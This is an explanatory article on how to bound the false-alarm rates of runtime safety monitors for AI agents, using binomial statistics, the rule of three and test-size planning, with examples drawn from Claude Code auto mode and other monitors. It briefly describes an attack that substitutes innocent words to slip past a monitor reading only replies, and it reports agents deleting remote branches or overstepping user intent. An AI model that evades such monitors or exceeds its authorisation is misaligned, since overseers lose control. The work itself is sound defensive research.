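# Statistical bounds on false-alarm rates for runtime monitors of AI agents

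## False alarms, monitors and confidence bounds

A runtime monitor is a program or model that checks an AI agent's inputs, reasoning, messages or actions as they occur and can raise an alarm. The agent is usually a language model that works through a task in many steps, talking with a user or calling tools such as a command line or a web browser. Safety training and tests before release cannot cover every request users make, which *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason to check outputs while the model is still producing them. An alarm may stop the output, pass the case to a stronger checker or bring in a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was a mistake.

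A false alarm is an alarm raised on harmless work. Each one interrupts a user or takes up a reviewer's time, and people soon learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many. A developer who wants to rely on a monitor therefore sets a tolerance, the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept, and looks for evidence that the monitor stays under it. A finite test cannot determine the true rate exactly, but the developer can use the test data to compute an upper confidence bound, a number that is at least as large as the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

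### What a monitor decides

Suppose a user tells a chatbot to write "food flavorings" wherever it means a chemical reagent, and then asks for a dangerous synthesis. The reply looks innocent on its own, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used this kind of substitution successfully against an earlier Anthropic monitor that read only the model's replies. A monitor that also reads the request has a better chance of recognising the attack. But a pastry chef who asks about real flavourings may use much the same words, and an alarm on that conversation would be false.

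A coding agent's monitor often judges tool calls, which are the commands the agent issues to other software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The monitor should block that command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. If the user had named those remote branches, blocking the command would have been a false alarm.

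Behind the alarm there is usually a score and a threshold. In the design that Schirmer and colleagues study, a second model estimates after each step the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor alarms at the first step where this estimate drops below a fixed value. Their false-alarm risk is a conditional probability:

P(the score drops below the threshold at some step, given that the whole sequence is safe)

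A harmless task, however long, counts as a false alarm if the score falls below the threshold at even one step.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A unit is whatever is counted as one trial, such as a tool call, a turn, a session or a user. Each unit is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either raises an alarm on it or does not. An alarm on a harmless unit is a false alarm (a type I error), and no alarm on a harmful unit is a miss (a type II error). The monitor is correct when it raises an alarm on a harmful unit or raises none on a harmless unit.

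A monitor named CURA supplies real numbers. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, built it for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and ran it on 361 tasks from a benchmark called OSWorld. The agent completed 290 tasks and failed 71. CURA's job is to catch failing runs, so a failed run takes the place of the harmful unit and a successful run that of the harmless one. At one setting CURA caught 42.3% of the failures and alarmed on 6.6% of the successes. If both rates held over all 361 runs, the counts would be roughly these:

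| | Failed run ("harmful") | Successful run ("harmless") |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 correct alarms | 19 false alarms |
| No alarm | 41 misses | 271 correct silences |

The false-alarm rate p, which much of the literature calls the false positive rate, is the share of harmless units on which the monitor alarms. Using only the right-hand column, this is 19 of 290, or 6.6%. The flag rate is the share of all units on which the monitor alarms, here 49 of 361, or 13.6%. The share of alarms that are false, which a reviewer sees when checking each alarm, is 19 of 49, or 39%.

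These three figures can move separately. Put the same monitor on a better agent that fails one task in a hundred, and suppose that it still catches 42.3% of failures and still alarms on 6.6% of successes. In 1,000 runs there are now 10 failures, of which it catches about four, and 990 successes, of which it flags about 65. The false-alarm rate has not changed at all. The flag rate has fallen to 7%, and the share of alarms that are false has risen to 94%. If h is the share of units that are harmful and d the share of those that the monitor catches, then

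flag rate = (1 − h)p + hd

share of alarms that are false = (1 − h)p ÷ flag rate

When harm is rare, nearly every alarm can be false even though the false-alarm rate p is small. A figure such as "94% of alarms were false" depends as much on how rarely the agent causes harm as on the monitor, so it isn't enough on its own to judge the monitor.

Developers themselves confuse flag rates with false-alarm rates. Cunningham and colleagues ran their monitor on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and report a flag rate of 0.05%, which they define as "the proportion of queries refused". *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's public summary of the work, gives the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-alarm rate. The mistake matters little here, because the first formula implies that p is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − h. If one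 query in a hundred were harmful, p would be at most 0.0505%. It could also be much lower, about 0.01% if four-fifths of the refused queries were harmful.

The confusion arises because an operator can read the flag rate from the logs, but can calculate the false-alarm rate only after someone decides which units were harmless, and live traffic is unlabelled. Bounds on p are therefore usually based on a test set of units already known to be harmless. Such a test doesn't measure misses, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would get a perfect score.

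### The binomial model

The running example is an invented test, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A developer collects 300 harmless sessions from a coding assistant, where a session is one agent run or conversation from first message to last. Each session is 20 turns long. The developer runs the monitor on all of them and counts the sessions in which it raises at least one alarm.

The standard model for such a count has four ingredients: n harmless units, k false alarms among them, one fixed false-alarm rate p, and outcomes that are independent, so that an alarm on one unit makes an alarm on another neither more nor less likely. The probability of exactly k false alarms is then

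P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k of the n units set off the alarm. The formula multiplies the chance of k alarms by the chance of n − k silences and counts every arrangement.

Suppose the true rate in the invented test is 1% per session. On average, three of the 300 sessions produce a false alarm, but the count varies widely between tests. By the formula, 4.9% of such tests produce no false alarms, 14.9% produce exactly one, 22.4% two, 22.5% three, and 35.3% four or more. About one developer in twenty testing this monitor would therefore see no false alarms, and would be wrong to report a rate of zero.

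The assumption of one fixed rate allows sessions to differ in their chance of a false alarm. A session about network security, for example, is more likely to trip a monitor than one about page layout. If the developer draws sessions independently and at random from a large pool of traffic, p is the average chance over that pool, and the binomial formula still holds exactly. The value of p then depends on the pool as well as the monitor.

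### What "95%" refers to

To find an upper confidence bound, the developer works out which false-alarm rates p could plausibly have produced as few as the k false alarms observed. For each candidate rate, the binomial formula gives the probability of k or fewer false alarms, and the developer rules out the rate if that probability is below 5%. The bound is the highest rate that remains. If 300 sessions produce no false alarms, a rate of 1% is narrowly ruled out, because it would give that result only 4.9% of the time, so the bound is slightly under 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of sessions n, gives almost the same answer.

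The 95% confidence level describes how often the bound would hold if the test were repeated. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the developer repeats the invented test a thousand times, with 300 fresh sessions each time. Each repetition gives its own k and therefore its own bound. The bound falls below 2% only when k is 0 or 1, which happens in about 1.7% of repetitions. In the other 98.3%, it is at or above the true rate. The figure is not exactly 95% because false alarms come in whole numbers. If the bound were also too low when k is 2, it would be too low in 6% of tests, more than the 5% allowed. The same argument works for any true rate, so the bound is never too low in more than 5% of tests.

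So the 95% describes the procedure over repeated tests, not the probability that p lies below the particular number the developer has just computed. The true rate is fixed, and this bound is either above it or not. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people commonly misread confidence intervals as giving such a probability. That requires a Bayesian credible interval, which needs a prior distribution, an assumption made before the test about which rates are likely. If twenty developers each test a monitor whose true rate is slightly above the tolerance, up to one of them, on average, will obtain a bound under it. The probability that this developer's monitor meets the tolerance is still zero, because its true rate is above the tolerance.

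The coverage of a bound or interval is how often it contains the true rate over repeated tests. Coverage can fall short of the stated level, and simulation is a good way to check because the true rate is known. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 data sets from each at several sample sizes, and counted how often various intervals contained the rate that had generated the data. With 100 observations, the standard "95%" interval based on the normal curve contained it only 92.5% of the time.

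A one-sided upper confidence bound is the right form for the claim "the false-alarm rate is at most p0", where p0 is the tolerance, because nobody objects if the rate turns out lower than expected. A two-sided 95% interval also gives a lower limit, which the claim doesn't use. It splits its permitted 5% of errors between true rates above the interval and true rates below it, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided 95% bound.

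The one-sided bound is also equivalent to a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the false-alarm rate exceeds p0, and rejects that assumption only if a number of false alarms as low as the one observed would then occur less than 5% of the time. This happens exactly when the upper bound is at or below p0. Kumar and colleagues calibrate CURA this way, using an exact binomial test of the hypothesis that the false-alarm rate is above the budget. If the test sample is too small, the hypothesis cannot be rejected even when there are no false alarms. In one experiment in Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), 23 independent harmless units were too few to support a ceiling of even 10%, so the procedure set no threshold despite zero false alarms.

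### The two assumptions underneath

Everything above assumes that the test units come from the same traffic the monitor will face and that their outcomes are independent. Both assumptions are questionable for data from conversations and agent runs.

The same monitor can have very different false-alarm rates on different material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, which sets graduate-level problems. If a service's harmless traffic were 99% like the first set and 1% like the second, its overall rate would be about 1.7%. If the harder questions grew to a fifth of the traffic, the rate would rise to 6.4% with no change to the classifier. A bound calculated from the earlier mix would no longer apply, and even while it did, it would not have bounded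 the rate for a particular group such as working chemists. Gao states explicitly that the confidence statement covers a new independent unit from the same distribution and does not extend to every subgroup at once. Tests also cannot match real use perfectly, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own evaluations. Users change what they ask for, and developers change the agent and its tools.

Independence fails because the parts of a conversation resemble one another. If a nurse's question about lethal doses trips the monitor at turn 3, her follow-up at turn 4 may well trip it again. This is more likely when the monitor reads the whole session, since most of its input is the same text as before. Sessions can also resemble one another when they come from the same user or repeat the same task.

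In the invented test, the developer has 300 sessions of 20 turns each, or 6,000 turns. In the extreme case where all 20 turns of a session share one outcome, those 6,000 turns carry only as much information as 300 independent ones, so a binomial bound with n = 6,000 is too low. If no session sets off the monitor, n = 6,000 gives a bound of about 0.05%, while n = 300 gives about 1%. If three sessions set it off, the developer counts 60 false alarms in 6,000 turns and computes a bound of about 1.2%, while three in 300 gives about 2.6%.

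## Setting a tolerable rate and the unit it is counted in

An upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate is of little use until the developer has set a tolerable rate, p0, that the bound must stay below. The developer should set p0 before seeing any test results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever rate the monitor reached. The choice of p0 depends mainly on how many alarms people can check and how much harm each false alarm does.

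### Reviewers' capacity

Suppose the coding assistant from the invented test goes into service with 10,000 sessions a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Three reviewers can each check 40 sessions a day, 120 in all. (These figures are invented too.) A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful sessions raises 8 correct alarms a day, which leaves room for 112 false ones. With 9,990 harmless sessions, the false-alarm rate can be at most 112 ÷ 9,990, or 1.12%. For N units a day and a capacity of C alarms,

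highest affordable p = (C − Nhd) ÷ (N(1 − h))

where h is again the share of units that are harmful and d the share of those that the monitor catches.

The operator should leave some room below this figure, because the number of alarms varies from day to day. At a true rate of 1%, the reviewers would receive about 108 alarms on an average day, but the number would exceed 120 by chance on roughly one day in nine. The developer in the invented test sets the tolerance at 1% of sessions.

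This calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally careful however many alarms they see, but there is evidence that they don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused an agent's commands one at a time. Partway through, the organisers replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the automated alternative. Still, if attention falls this way, a high false-alarm rate also lets harm through, because reviewers start dismissing correct alarms.

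### When harm is rare

Capacity limits the number of alarms, but an operator may also care what share of them are real. Suppose one unit in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of harmful units. Every 10,000 units then produce 0.8 correct alarms on average. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% adds about 40 false alarms, so about 2% of alarms are correct (0.8 ÷ 40.8) and a reviewer has to open about 51 cases to find a real one. A rate of 0.05% adds about five false alarms, so about 14% are correct (0.8 ÷ 5.8) and the reviewer has to open about seven cases.

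Better detection hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught every harmful unit, only 2.4% of alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. An operator who wants at most a share s of the alarms to be false needs

p0 = s · h · d ÷ ((1 − s)(1 − h))

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.008%, or one false alarm in 12,500 harmless units. By the rule of three, the developer would have to run about 37,500 independent harmless units without a false alarm to support that claim. Many operators will find it more practical to accept that most alarms are false and make each one easier to handle.

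Benchmarks can understate the share of alarms that are false. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from agent safety monitors in four combinations of monitor and data set, and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were on safe runs. These shares are far below 98%, but they depend on how many unsafe runs the benchmark contains. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of unsafe runs and 20% of safe ones. If a fifth of the runs in a benchmark are unsafe, half of the monitor's alarms will be false. In a service where one run in 10,000 is unsafe, more than 99.9% of them will be.

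### The price of one false alarm

Let K be the cost of one false alarm and L the loss that the operator avoids by catching one harmful unit. The monitor is worth running as long as the false alarms cost no more than the catches save:

(1 − h) · p · K ≤ h · d · L

If one unit in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor detects 80% of harmful units, and a catch is worth 1,000 false alarms, the break-even false-alarm rate is 8%. If a catch is worth only 100 false alarms, the break-even rate is 0.8%. At these rates the monitor does no net good, so the tolerable rate should be well below them. The number of false alarms a catch is worth, K, depends heavily on what the system does after an alarm, which the developer can change.

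For example, auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Read-only tools and edits inside the project directory go ahead without a check. Shell commands, web fetches and most other actions go to a fast first stage, which answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding.

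In March 2026 Anthropic published results for 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The monitor's first stage alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5%, and the full pipeline had a rate of 0.4%. A false alarm at the first stage therefore only requires some extra computation, and the rest of the pipeline clears most of them. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% for the full pipeline.

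When the second stage also blocks a harmless action, the session continues. The agent receives the denial with an instruction to look for a safer way and usually finds one, so Anthropic says a false positive leads to a single retry. The system stops the agent and asks the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it ends the process. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session would need 5,000 calls on average to collect 20 false denials. If calls were independent, the chance of false denials on any given three in a row would be about one in 16 million. The true chance is probably much higher, since an agent's second attempt tends to resemble its first.

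### Calls or sessions

Whether a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call is good depends on what an alarm triggers. If it triggers a retry, a session of 100 calls has 0.4 unnecessary retries on average, which a user would barely notice. If it ends the session, the user would care about the chance of at least one false alarm in the 100 calls, which is much larger than 0.4%.

The conversion takes two steps when calls are independent. Each harmless call passes without an alarm with probability 1 − p, so all n calls pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The session rate, meaning the share of harmless sessions with at least one alarm, is what remains:

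session rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Applied to auto mode's published rates, the formula gives:

| Calls in the session | First stage alone (8.5% per call) | Full pipeline (0.4% per call) | Highest possible at 0.4% per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 33% | 40% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 87% | 100% |

Both n and p must be based on the same kind of calls. Anthropic describes its sample as actual tool calls but does not say whether the sample includes calls that skip the classifier. If the 0.4% rate applies only to calls the classifier checks, and it checks 30 of the 100 calls in a session, the chance of at least one false alarm in that session is 11%, not 33%.

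Without independence the formula no longer holds, but for sessions of n calls each, the session rate still lies between p and min(1, np). It is at least p because a session with an alarm on one particular call counts as a session with an alarm, and at most np because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If p is 0.4% and n is 100, the session rate can be anywhere from 0.4% to 40%.

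Both ends of the range can occur. The lower end occurs when all the calls in a session share one outcome, so 0.4% of sessions contain only alarms and the rest contain none. The upper end occurs when, for example, every session of 100 calls includes exactly one push to a remote repository, and the monitor alarms on 40% of pushes and on nothing else. The rate per call is still 0.4%, but 40% of sessions have an alarm. Independence falls between these cases, so it is not a safe assumption, although alarms on real agents often bunch together, which lowers the session rate.

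Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how often a monitor with a fixed per-call false-alarm rate flags a whole session. In his experiments, one agent holds a secret, such as a deploy token, and another presses it for up to 20 rounds to reveal it. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, tries to flag the call that will leak the secret before the model writes anything. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control sessions where nobody asked for the secret. Sessions in which the agent held out had a median of 23 calls. If flags were independent, about 69% of these sessions would have at least one, and 59% did. Any bunching of flags within sessions was therefore not enough to make a per-call rate of 5% tolerable.

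Raghav concludes that the unit should depend on what a flag triggers. If a flag sends one call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the workload. If it halts the agent, the rate per session matters, and keeping that rate low means catching far fewer leaking calls. The probe caught 82% of them at the 5% threshold, but only 21% at a stricter threshold that flagged about one harmless session in twenty. Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test sessions themselves to show the trade-off, so results on new data could be worse.

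*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) considers monitors that check each step separately and alarm if any step looks bad. It treats the sum of the per-step false-alarm rates as a budget, and shows that checking more steps, without better evidence at each step, improves detection mainly by using more of that budget. A developer can use the same sum to divide a session's tolerance among its turns. In the invented test, a tolerance of 1% per session of 20 turns is certain to hold if the rate per turn is at most 1% ÷ 20, or 0.05%. Assuming that false alarms are independent across turns would raise this limit only to 0.0502%.

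The per-turn limit may still be stricter than necessary. If alarms cluster heavily in a few sessions, a monitor with a much higher per-turn rate could meet the session tolerance. The developer can avoid this problem by counting sessions directly, as in the hypothetical test.

Changing the unit from calls to sessions also changes what counts as harmless, because a session is harmless only if every call in it is. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, and harmful calls occur independently, about 1% of 100-call sessions contain at least one. If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call and detects 80% of harmful calls, about 2% of the calls that raise an alarm are harmful, and about 2.6% of the sessions with an alarm contain a harmful call. Counting by session reduces the number of cases to review, but most of them are still false alarms.

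### The Gusto figure

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports a session-level figure from outside Anthropic. The team at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, found in its own analysis that roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included an auto mode denial. This is close to the 9.5% expected for sessions of 25 calls if calls are independent, but the match does not by itself confirm the 0.4% rate.

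Gusto's 10% figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's false-alarm rate, because Gusto counted every denial, including those that rightly stopped something. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that when auto mode stopped him, the agent had been drifting from his request, which would make that denial correct. The length of the sessions is also unknown. If they ran to 100 calls or more, 10% would suggest a lower rate per call, alarms that cluster, or both. The figures also come from different users, Gusto's engineers and Anthropic's employees, each with their own tools and settings.

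The monitor has also changed since the March results. Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the repository it protects and new rules about sharing data, but the company's August announcement includes no new false-positive rate. The Gusto figure roughly measures how often users of auto mode meet a denial, but not how often the denial was a mistake.

### When a flag rate will do

Gusto has a flag rate, and operators often have nothing better. The false-alarm rate p is at most the flag rate divided by 1 − h, where h is the fraction of queries that are harmful. To use this bound, the operator needs only an upper limit on h, and a generous guess is often enough. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their flag rate of 0.05% from a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores live traffic without acting on the result. It ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and the first stage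 passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. The false-alarm rate would be at most 0.056% if a tenth of the queries had been harmful, and at most 0.1% if half had been. An operator with a tolerance of 0.1% per query could therefore accept the flag rate as evidence without labelling any queries, provided the month's traffic is typical.

The unit here is a query, and the conversion to users works as before. If the false-alarm rate were as high as 0.05% and queries were independent, 39% of users who sent 1,000 harmless queries would get at least one refusal.

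Flag rates are a poor way to compare monitors. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.036% for an earlier two-stage version and 0.050% for the final one, which was harder to attack. The increase could come from more false alarms, more correct flags, or a change in traffic, and we cannot tell which from the flag rates alone. Rates from a shadow deployment, where the monitor blocks nothing, may also differ from those in real use, where someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question and set off the monitor again.

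The same inequality applies to Gusto with sessions as the unit. If one session in twenty contained an action that auto mode should block, the false-alarm rate per session, meaning the share of harmless sessions with a denial, would be at most 10.5%. This bound is loose if many of the denials were correct.

### Deciding which alarms were false

To get more than a ceiling on the false-alarm rate, someone has to label the alarms, but not the rest of the traffic. If N units produce F false alarms, the false-alarm rate is F ÷ (N(1 − h)), which is practically F ÷ N when harm is rare. When there are too many alarms to check, reviewers can label a sample of them, but it must be random. Yan and colleagues built a method that saves reviewers time by putting the alarms most likely to be false at the front of the queue, but the share of false alarms there is a poor estimate of the share among all alarms.

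A developer can also settle the labels before the test by building tasks that are harmless by design. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 102 coding tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. They gave each task a "safe twin" with the same request, files and command but a harmless tool, so any block on a twin is a false block. Auto mode blocked four of the 102 twins (3.9%). This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.4%, because Wu and colleagues counted tasks rather than calls, ran the classifier on a different model, and chose twins that look exactly like dangerous tasks from the outside. One guard model in the same comparison blocked none of the twins and none of the dangerous commands.

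Labels assigned by design depend on which definition of "harmless" is used. A twin is harmless because of what the tool does, whereas the branch deletion that auto mode should stop is harmful because the user may not have authorised it, even if nobody needed the branches. When Anthropic reviewed real sessions in May and June 2026, it had a model grade each on two scales, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Moving the line between harmless and harmful on such scales changes some alarms from correct to false, so the operator should fix the line together with the tolerance.

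Even a mechanical rule can mislabel sessions. Raghav counted a leak whenever the exact secret appeared in the agent's output, which needs no judgement. In two sessions, this rule counted a leak when the agent had only written the secret back into the protected file, as its rules allowed. An alarm in either session would be wrongly counted as correct. Wu and colleagues had to revise another benchmark's automatic judge because it labelled harmless behaviour as harmful, an error that would also hide false alarms.

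Labelling errors matter most on the units that set off an alarm. If labellers wrongly mark 100 of 10,000 harmless units as harmful, and the monitor raised no alarm on any of them, the estimated rate rises by only about 1% of its value. Errors on units that did set off an alarm directly raise or lower the count of false alarms.

Harmful units mistakenly included in the harmless set raise the measured false-alarm rate. If a share e of the set is harmful, the measured rate is (1 − e)p + ed, where p is the true false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate on harmful units. Anthropic's 0.4% corresponds to about 40 denials in 10,000 calls, a count with its own sampling error, and Anthropic does not explain how it established that the calls were benign. The full pipeline caught 83% of the real cases of overstepping. At that rate, 48 such cases among the 10,000 calls would account for all 40 denials,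 and the true false-alarm rate would be close to zero. Because this error raises the measured rate, an upper bound based on it is conservative.

The dangerous error is accepting a false alarm as correct, because it lowers both the false-alarm count and the bound. If reviewers accepted a quarter of 40 false alarms, the measured rate would drop from 0.4% to 0.3%, and the session rate for 100 independent calls would drop from 33% to 26%. A reviewer who reads the monitor's explanation first may be inclined to agree with it. Developers can guard against this by mixing alarmed and silent units and hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has labeled the unit.

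Users' decisions cannot replace such labels. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and most testers in its study approved a plainly dangerous command. An operator who treated every approval as proof that the action was harmless would count many correct alarms as false.

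## Bounding the rate when no false alarm was seen

Suppose the monitor raises no alarms in any of the 300 sessions of the hypothetical test. The upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate then has a simple formula.

### Deriving the rule of three

If each session independently sets off the monitor with probability p, the chance that none of n sessions does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

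(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides gives the exact answer:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The shortcut comes from taking natural logarithms instead, which gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 2.996. Rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 sessions, the exact bound is 0.994% and the rule gives 1%. Both approximations raise the result, so the rule never understates the bound. It is tolerably accurate even for small tests. With 20 units, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%.

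The rule comes from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it widely known in 1983 with an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell one of the 1983 examples. A dye that radiologists had long used caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new dye caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule puts the upper bound on the new dye's rate at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old dye, so this result does not show that the new dye is safer.

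Surgeons made the same mistake with keyhole operations, taking zero observed complications to mean zero risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the upper bound on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

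Some reports on AI monitors also give false-alarm rates of zero. One guard model that Wu and colleagues tested blocked none of 102 harmless coding tasks. If those tasks were independent draws from real work, the model's false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.9%. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a defence that scores users' queries for signs of an attempt to copy the model and gives suspicious users a lure. The defence's reported false-trigger rate on 8,242 benign queries is 0.0%. If there were no triggers, the bound is 0.036% per query. Four triggers would also round to 0.0% but raise the bound to about 0.11%, so developers should report the count as well as the percentage.

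### Other confidence levels

The 3 in the rule is −ln 0.05, rounded. For another confidence level, the developer replaces 0.05 with the permitted chance of error:

| One-sided confidence | Bound is roughly | Exact bound for 300 clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30/n | 0.76% |
| 95% | 3.00/n | 0.99% |
| 97.5% | 3.69/n | 1.22% |
| 99% | 4.61/n | 1.52% |

The 97.5% row is also the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, because such an interval allows a 2.5% error on each side. Statistical software often prints two-sided intervals by default, so a developer with 300 clean sessions may read off 1.22% and wrongly conclude that the monitor has missed a tolerance of 1%. The one-sided bound is the right one for this claim, and by that bound the monitor has met the tolerance. Meeting it by the two-sided figure would take 368 clean sessions.

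The opposite mistake also occurs. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a report on a medical device, gives 3/n as the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, but it is the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval.

A two-sided 95% interval reserves only 2.5% of its 5% error allowance for the upper end, even when there are no alarms and the lower limit, being zero, cannot be too high. The other 2.5% is reserved for tests that do produce alarms, where the lower limit can be too high, because the 95% describes the procedure over all the results the test could have produced. To use the whole 5% for the upper limit, the developer should choose the one-sided form before the test and say so in the report.

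### How many harmless units to test

The same equation gives the size of the test. For a tolerance p0, the developer needs the smallest n for which (1 − p0)ⁿ is at most 0.05, which means

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p0)

| Tolerance | Clean units needed at 95% | Clean units needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The invented test's 300 sessions are therefore one more than a tolerance of 1% requires. Gao's 23 harmless units are too few for an upper bound of 10% at this confidence level, because that bound requires 29.

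In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) derive the figure of 2,995 for detectors of AI-written text, where a false alarm is an alert on a document that a person wrote. They set three conditions, which apply equally to runtime monitors. The tester must fix the detector and the number of documents before seeing any results, must not reuse documents that helped to build the detector, and must draw the documents independently. They warn that documents with shared authors or related prompts can violate independence.

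The choice of unit greatly affects how much data the developer needs. Certifying the per-turn limit of 0.05%, which guarantees the session tolerance of 1%, takes 5,990 independent turns without a false alarm. The 6,000 turns in the invented test are not enough, because they come from only 300 sessions and turns in the same session may not be independent. To be safe, the developer would have to take one turn from each of 5,990 sessions. Supporting the session-level claim by counting whole sessions takes only 299 sessions without a false alarm.

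### The price of demanding zero alarms

A zero-alarm test needs the fewest trials to support a given tolerance, but it fails many good monitors. A monitor with true false-alarm rate p passes 299 trials with probability (1 − p)²⁹⁹. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, calculates that this probability is 4.95% when p is 1%, the tolerance, as intended, but only 22.3% when p is 0.5%. A monitor with half the tolerated rate would therefore raise at least one false alarm and fail more than three times out of four.

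A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed maximum, passes only 74% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.035%.

Testing more sessions while still demanding zero alarms makes this worse, since every further session is another chance to fail. The developer can instead allow a few alarms in a larger test, and choose the size so that a monitor at 1% still passes no more than 5% of the time:

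| Plan | True rate 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms in 299 sessions | 5.0% | 22% | 47% | 74% |
| At most 1 in 473 | 5.0% | 32% | 67% | 92% |
| At most 5 in 1,050 | 5.0% | 57% | 95% | 99.9% |

All three plans give the same protection against passing a bad monitor, but they differ in how likely they are to pass a good one. Allowing five alarms in 1,050 sessions takes three and a half times as many sessions as the zero-alarm plan, and raises the chance of passing a 0.5% monitor from 22% to 57%. To raise that chance to 90%, the developer would need to allow 17 alarms in about 2,550 sessions. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes many sessions when the true rate is 0.5%, and far fewer when it is 0.1%.

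Before choosing a plan, the developer needs a rough idea of the monitor's true rate, perhaps from a small trial on separate data. For example, the drug-safety study *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned for 1,250 patients and noted that, if none had a liver problem, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But 16 liver problems were expected in this population, which made a count of zero practically impossible, so the study had to include a comparison group to get a usable answer.

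### Adding sessions or starting again

Suppose the developer plans for 299 clean sessions and one of them sets off the monitor. According to the table, one alarm in 473 sessions would also have been a pass, so the developer runs another 174 sessions, sees no more alarms and reports a bound of 1%.

A developer who sees one alarm in 299 sessions can't validly switch to the 473-session plan that allows one alarm. Each plan alone passes a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate no more than 5% of the time, but switching gives the monitor two ways to pass. It passes if the first 299 sessions are clean, or if they contain one alarm and the next 174 are clean, for a total probability of 7.6%. A developer who keeps extending the test in this way, up to five alarms in 1,049 sessions, passes such a monitor almost 13% of the time. If the developer had chosen the five-alarm plan at the start, the figure would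 have been 5%.

Stopping early is harmless in one case, when an alarm occurs under a zero-alarm plan. The remaining sessions cannot change the result, so the tester can record a failure and skip them.

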